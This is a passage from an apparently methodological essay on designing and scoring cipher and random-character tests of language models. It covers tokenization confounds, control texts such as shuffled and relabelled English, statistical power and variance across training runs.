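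Random tokens can include some that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data, a problem that random letters largely avoid. Such tokens can exist because developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and from different text. They can cause a model to produce garbled or invented text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) calls them under-trained tokens and presents methods for finding them automatically. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) analyses 7,895 of them, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes to repair them by splitting the affected text differently, without retraining the model.

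A model may fail to copy an under-trained token even if its copying mechanism works, because it has had little practice producing that token and may not distinguish it well from other rare ones. If 2 per cent of the vocabulary had this problem, and the model gave each of those tokens a probability of one in a million when it should have copied them, its average loss on the second copy would be about 0.28 nats, assuming it copied everything else perfectly. That could make a model that copies well look mediocre, but it is far below the 13.8 nats that Godey and Artzi measured for their standard model.

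Tokens that are merely uncommon are much more numerous and could have contributed more to that failure. But the version with a copying component succeeded, so it must have recognized most of the rare tokens well enough to find them again. This suggests that the standard model failed at least partly because it had trouble producing them. No one seems to have directly measured how much rare tokens affect tests with repeated random sequences.

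### Which results are exposed?

Korrapati and colleagues' cipher experiments avoid these problems because their models read one letter per token. The character-level versions of Huang and colleagues' lexinvariant models avoid them too.

Tokenization can distort tests of large pretrained models on random letters, including tests that ask models to decode ciphers, unless researchers match the tokens as well as the text. It can also distort copying tests. A run of 300 b's may split into tokens of several b's each, so tokenization could explain part of the trouble that large models had with repeated letters. But Guo and colleagues found the same weakness in small transformers trained from scratch, so tokenization is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

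Tests with random tokens avoid the splitting problem, but they can include tokens that rarely appeared in training. Godey and Artzi's test is the clearest example. Ji-An and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using common tokens, and Feucht and colleagues largely avoid it by using shuffled documents.

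## How should a random-character test be designed and scored?

A good random-character test uses several altered texts, not just uniformly random letters, and scores letters that have already appeared in the prompt separately from new ones. Uniformly random letters form no English words, follow no English order, include no especially common letters and repeat less often. Any of these four differences could cause a drop in accuracy. No one seems to have run the whole series below on a cipher, so its predicted scores come from calculation, though most of its controls have precedents in other research.

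### Five test texts

The worked case uses the substitution model of Korrapati and colleagues. All five texts use the same 26 letters, the same kind of key and the same alternation of ciphertext and plaintext. The English messages should not appear in the model's training data. The examples start from "the weather" with the space removed.

| Plaintext | Example | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | theweather | Everything | Nothing |
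| Shuffled English | ehtraewteh | The letter counts of each message | Letter order and words |
| Independent letters at English frequencies | otnaeislet | Average letter frequencies | Order, words and the letter counts of each message |
| Relabelled English | kzbobjkzbn | Every repetition | Familiar letters and spellings |
| Uniform letters | vjqmcaxkzw | The alphabet | All of the above |

Each comparison between two of these texts isolates a different cue.

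| Comparison | Cue |
|---|---|
| English and shuffled English | Letter order and vocabulary |
| Shuffled English and independent letters | Letter counts peculiar to one message, such as many z's in a passage about zebras |
| English and relabelled English | Knowledge of which letters English uses, and where |
| Independent and uniform letters | Letter frequencies, which affect both guessing and repetition |
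| Relabelled English and uniform letters | How often letters repeat |

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) used a similar series for words, but altered the training text instead of the test text. They trained one set of models on sentences with the words shuffled and another on words drawn independently at their usual frequencies. After further training on ordinary language tasks, the first set scored an average of 3.3 points below models trained on normal text, and the second 18 points below. Both altered texts lack word order, but a shuffled sentence keeps related words together. A study with only one of these controls would have given a misleading idea of how much word order matters.

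They also made intermediate versions that kept some runs of two, three or four words intact. The equivalent for a cipher would be to shuffle English in blocks of two or three letters, which would show how much neighbouring text the model uses. *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020) and *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) are precedents for the last step in the series, since both compare training on uniformly random words or tokens with training on random ones drawn at natural frequencies.

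### Relabelled English

To relabel a message, a program replaces each plaintext letter with a partner chosen by a random permutation, and then enciphers the result. It should draw a new permutation for every message. It can also adjust the key so that the ciphertext doesn't change. Suppose the original key turns "hello" into "qmxxa", and the relabelling turns "hello" into "wrbbu". A new key that sends w to q, r to m, b to x and u to a gives "qmxxa" again. The two prompts are then

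q h m e x l x l a o

q w m r x b x b a u

The English and relabelled English versions of the test have the same ciphertext and the same repetitions, so a lookup decoder succeeds and fails at the same positions in both and gets the same score. This makes relabelled English a cleaner control than uniform letters, which lower the score of even a perfect lookup decoder.

Huang and colleagues showed that a model can work out a relabelling of English from a few hundred characters of context. Even so, the best possible accuracy on letters that have not yet appeared in the prompt does not approach that for ordinary English as the prompt gets longer. Suppose a decoder has worked out that the next letter of the original message is v, which has not appeared before. Nothing in the prompt shows which unused letter the relabelling assigned to v. If the prompt contains d different letters, the other 26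 − d are equally likely, so the best guess is right with probability 1/(26 − d).

As with uniform letters, expecting common English letters therefore hurts predictions only when it overrides the pairs. A stricter version would swap common letters with rare ones, such as e with z and t with q, so that this expectation is misleading for new letters too. A model that guessed the most common unused English letter would then nearly always be wrong.

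Having a wrong expectation can affect a model's accuracy very differently from having none. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the formal rules of a small programming language and asked them for the result of running a program. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction. In another, they replaced the familiar symbols with symbols from a rare script. Accuracy on short programs, for one of the study's two ways of writing the rules, was as follows.

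| Model | Normal symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 70B | 88% | 58% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

Exchanging meanings hurt most models' performance much more, though not Gemini 2.5 Pro's. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports a similar pattern when terms in game rules were renamed. Random strings and placeholders such as "term1" hurt performance less than dictionary words whose ordinary meanings conflicted with the rules.

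A test can also relabel only some of the letters. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested three GPT models and people on letter puzzles using alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places. On simple puzzles, the models' accuracy fell sharply with altered alphabets, while people's accuracy stayed high. Relabelling the same numbers of letters in a cipher test would show whether accuracy declines steadily as the text becomes less familiar.

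Another option is to swap letters only with others of similar frequency, such as e with t or a with o. Fang and colleagues restricted their token replacements in this way because models tend to handle common tokens better. In a cipher test, this would destroy English spelling but keep letter frequencies roughly the same, which would help to separate the effect of spelling from that of letter frequency.

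### What to record for each answer

Overall accuracy mixes letters that the model could look up with letters that it could only guess. To separate them, the program should record five things for every answer:

1. how many examples came before it;
2. whether the ciphertext letter had already appeared;
3. how many different letters the prompt had shown;
4. which letter the model ranked highest;
5. the probability that the model gave the right letter.

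A model can have a better average loss than another and still be worse at retrieving information from earlier in a document. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) found an example in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, which compares a standard transformer with models that compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. On web text, they separated rare two-token sequences that had already occurred in the same document, which made up only 1.7 per cent of the text, from all other tokens. One of the fixed-memory models had a loss 0.12 nats higher than the transformer's on these repeats and 0.02 nats lower on everything else, so its average loss was slightly lower.

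They also grouped the repeats by distance. The same model's disadvantage was 0.07 nats when the earlier occurrence was fewer than 512 tokens back and 0.33 nats when it was further away. A cipher test could group shown letters by how far back they last appeared, which would show whether a model looks up only recent pairs.

The model's answers for new letters can show whether it has learned that the key is one-to-one, which the published comparison left open. The program can count how often the model guesses a plaintext letter already in use. It can also test whether the model uses elimination by showing it 25 different letters and asking for the 26th.

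Checking whether the model still relies on English letter frequencies requires its probabilities. For uniform letters and relabelled English, the ideal predictor has a loss of zero on a letter already shown and log₂(26 − d) bits on a new one, where d is the number of different letters shown so far. With eight shown, that is 4.17 bits. A predictor that weights the unused letters by their English frequencies has a higher average loss on new letters. A model whose losses match that predictor's is still relying on those frequencies.

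Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, used this kind of comparison on artificial sequences. They trained transformers on 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of hidden values, and then randomly relabelled the symbols in the test. They calculated that an ideal predictor that still expected the old labels would end up with 2.24 bits more loss per symbol than one that knew the source. The transformer's extra loss was 2.31 bits, so it behaved almost exactly like the predictor that expected the old labels.

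Wrong expectations often matter less as examples accumulate. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares two ideal predictors, one with the right expectations about the noise in a set of numbers and one with the wrong expectations, and both converge to the true value. But a real model may not behave like either predictor. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), transformers trained on enough different tasks could solve new tasks that an ideal predictor expecting only the training tasks could not.

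### Predicted scores

The table gives expected scores after 50 examples. The figures for real and shuffled English are approximate. Running the lookup decoder on the actual test prompts would give their exact coverage.

The last column describes a hypothetical model that, for a fifth of the shown letters, ignores the pairs and writes a letter that would fit English text. The calculation assumes that half of these guesses are right when the message is English.

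| Plaintext | Lookup decoder, all letters | Best possible, new letters | Best possible, all letters | English-leaning model, shown letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | over 35% | over 93% | 90% |
| Shuffled English | 89.5% | about 35% | about 93% | about 82% |
| Independent, English frequencies | 89.5% | 35% | 93% | about 82% |
| Relabelled English | 89.5% | 11% | 91% | 81% |
| Uniform letters | 85.9% | 27% | 89.7% | 81% |

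A pure lookup decoder gets 100 per cent of shown letters right in every row. The English-leaning model loses most of its accuracy on shown letters once the letters are shuffled, because it was relying on spelling. A model that favoured common letters such as e would lose little accuracy from shuffling, and its accuracy would drop only when the text was relabelled or uniform. The point in the series where accuracy falls therefore helps to identify which cue the model was using.

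Uniform text and relabelled English need separate benchmarks for new letters because they leave different numbers of candidates to choose from. After 50 examples, a uniform prompt lacks fewer than four letters of the alphabet on average, while an English prompt lacks eight or nine. A model that got 27 per cent of new letters right would therefore be doing no better than chance on uniform text but more than twice as well as chance on relabelled English.

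Relabelling English removes the useful letter frequencies without changing how often letters repeat. After ten examples, the best possible score on relabelled English is about 49 per cent, so losing those frequencies accounts for only seven points of the 20-point drop from English frequencies to uniform letters.

### How many prompts?

Suppose the aim is to distinguish accuracies of 85.9 and 89.5 per cent, the lookup scores on uniform and English text after 50 examples. A common standard is to allow a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and to require 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The number of independent prompts needed for each text is

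n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two chosen percentages. The accuracies give 7.85 × 0.2151 / 0.036², or about 1,300 prompts per text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general version of this formula for comparing language models.

The required number of prompts grows quickly as the difference shrinks. Distinguishing 89 from 90 per cent would take nearly 15,000 prompts per text, which is still practical for a small cipher model because a program can generate the messages and keys. Shown letters need fewer prompts, since the benchmark is 100 per cent. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 shown letters from separate prompts, its error rate is unlikely to be above 1 per cent, because a model with that error rate would make at least one mistake 95 per cent of the time.

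The 1,300 must be separate prompts with separate keys, not positions in a few long prompts, because answers within a prompt depend on the same key and the same missing letters. An English prompt with no z in its first 50 examples will almost certainly still have none after 60. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group when estimating the uncertainty of an average. In one reading test with several questions per passage, this made the standard error about three times as large. Ignoring the grouping there would overstate the amount of independent data about ninefold.

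### Comparing the same prompts

Relabelled English allows a more sensitive comparison because each relabelled prompt is paired with an English prompt that has identical ciphertext. These pairs can be scored with McNemar's test, which Fang and colleagues used for their consistent and inconsistent ciphers. The test counts only the pairs in which the model gets exactly one version right.

Suppose the model succeeds on only the English version in 40 of 1,300 pairs, and on only the relabelled version in 10. If relabelling made no difference, these 50 pairs should split about evenly. The actual split is more than four standard errors from even, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Treating the prompts as two unrelated groups would give a difference of 2.3 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.1, which is barely significant.

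If the question is whether English overrides the pairs, this test should use only letters that appear in them. Even an ideal decoder's accuracy on other letters will differ between the English and relabelled English versions, because only the English version gives useful hints about those letters.

The control task is another precedent for such comparisons. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then subtracts accuracy on these labels from accuracy on real ones to judge whether a probe has found linguistic information or merely memorized words. Subtracting scores also makes sense for English and relabelled English, because the same answers can be looked up in both, but it would be misleading for English and uniform letters, which have different coverage.

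A control based on Fang and colleagues' inconsistent cipher changes the key instead of the plaintext. A program replaces every ciphertext letter with a new random letter each time, so the pairs no longer contain a rule. Any accuracy above chance on English must then come from predicting English. That score may underestimate what the model could do by prediction alone, because the false pairs could mislead it. On uniform letters, every model should score 3.8 per cent under this control, so a higher score would point to a mistake in the test.

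### Several training runs

More prompts make the estimate for one trained model more precise, but they don't show whether another training run would give the same result. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the same language model 100 times on the same task, changing only the random elements of training. Accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent on ordinary test questions, but from 0 to 66.2 per cent on one kind of sentence designed to expose a shortcut.

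Results from separate runs can also fall into distinct groups. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines 79 transformers that had learned to turn English statements into questions with perfect accuracy on the training distribution. On sentences where two possible rules gave different answers, the models split into two groups, each mostly following a different rule. An average over such groups may not describe any actual model. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) makes the same point about arithmetic, where the average rose smoothly with model size even though individual runs mostly either succeeded or failed.

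A cipher study should report every run separately. If 20 per cent of runs produced a model that relied on English, a study with five runs would have a 33 per cent chance of producing no such model, and a study with ten runs would have an 11 per cent chance. Ten runs seem feasible for models this small.

### A model trained on uniform letters

A low score on uniform letters could also mean that the network is too small or needs more training. Researchers can check this by training a second model with the same design and number of steps, but on enciphered uniform letters. If this reference model also falls short of the best possible score, English training can't be the only cause. If it reaches that score and the English-trained model doesn't, the training text is the likely reason.

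Feder and Urbanke found that a transformer's size and training can greatly affect its loss. In one of their tasks, two-layer transformers had an extra loss of about 0.14 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols, compared with 0.038 for the ideal predictor. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040. Someone who had tested only the two-layer models might have attributed their higher loss to the test sequences rather than to the network.

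The reference model is also a useful baseline on English messages. It should look up shown letters and choose among the unused ones without favouring common letters, which would give it about 49 per cent accuracy after ten examples. The English-trained model's lead over it on the same prompts measures how much knowledge of English improves accuracy. Feder and Urbanke made a similar comparison with biased coins, testing one model trained on only two possible biases and another trained on the whole range. On sequences with one of the two biases, the first model's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower, almost exactly the 2.290-bit difference expected between ideal predictors.

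### Changes for large pretrained models

For large pretrained models, the texts should also match in token count as well as length, and the test should check that the model understands the format. Lewis and Mitchell did this by asking for the letter before or after a given one in each altered alphabet. The models could usually answer even when they failed the puzzles. The equivalent for a cipher is to ask about a single pair that the prompt has just shown.

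These models may also give different answers to the same question when they sample their output. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers and comparing models on the same questions can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable. When the answer is a single token, reading its probability instead of sampling it removes this noise.

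None of the five texts changes the structure of the cipher, so a Vigenère test also needs new key lengths.
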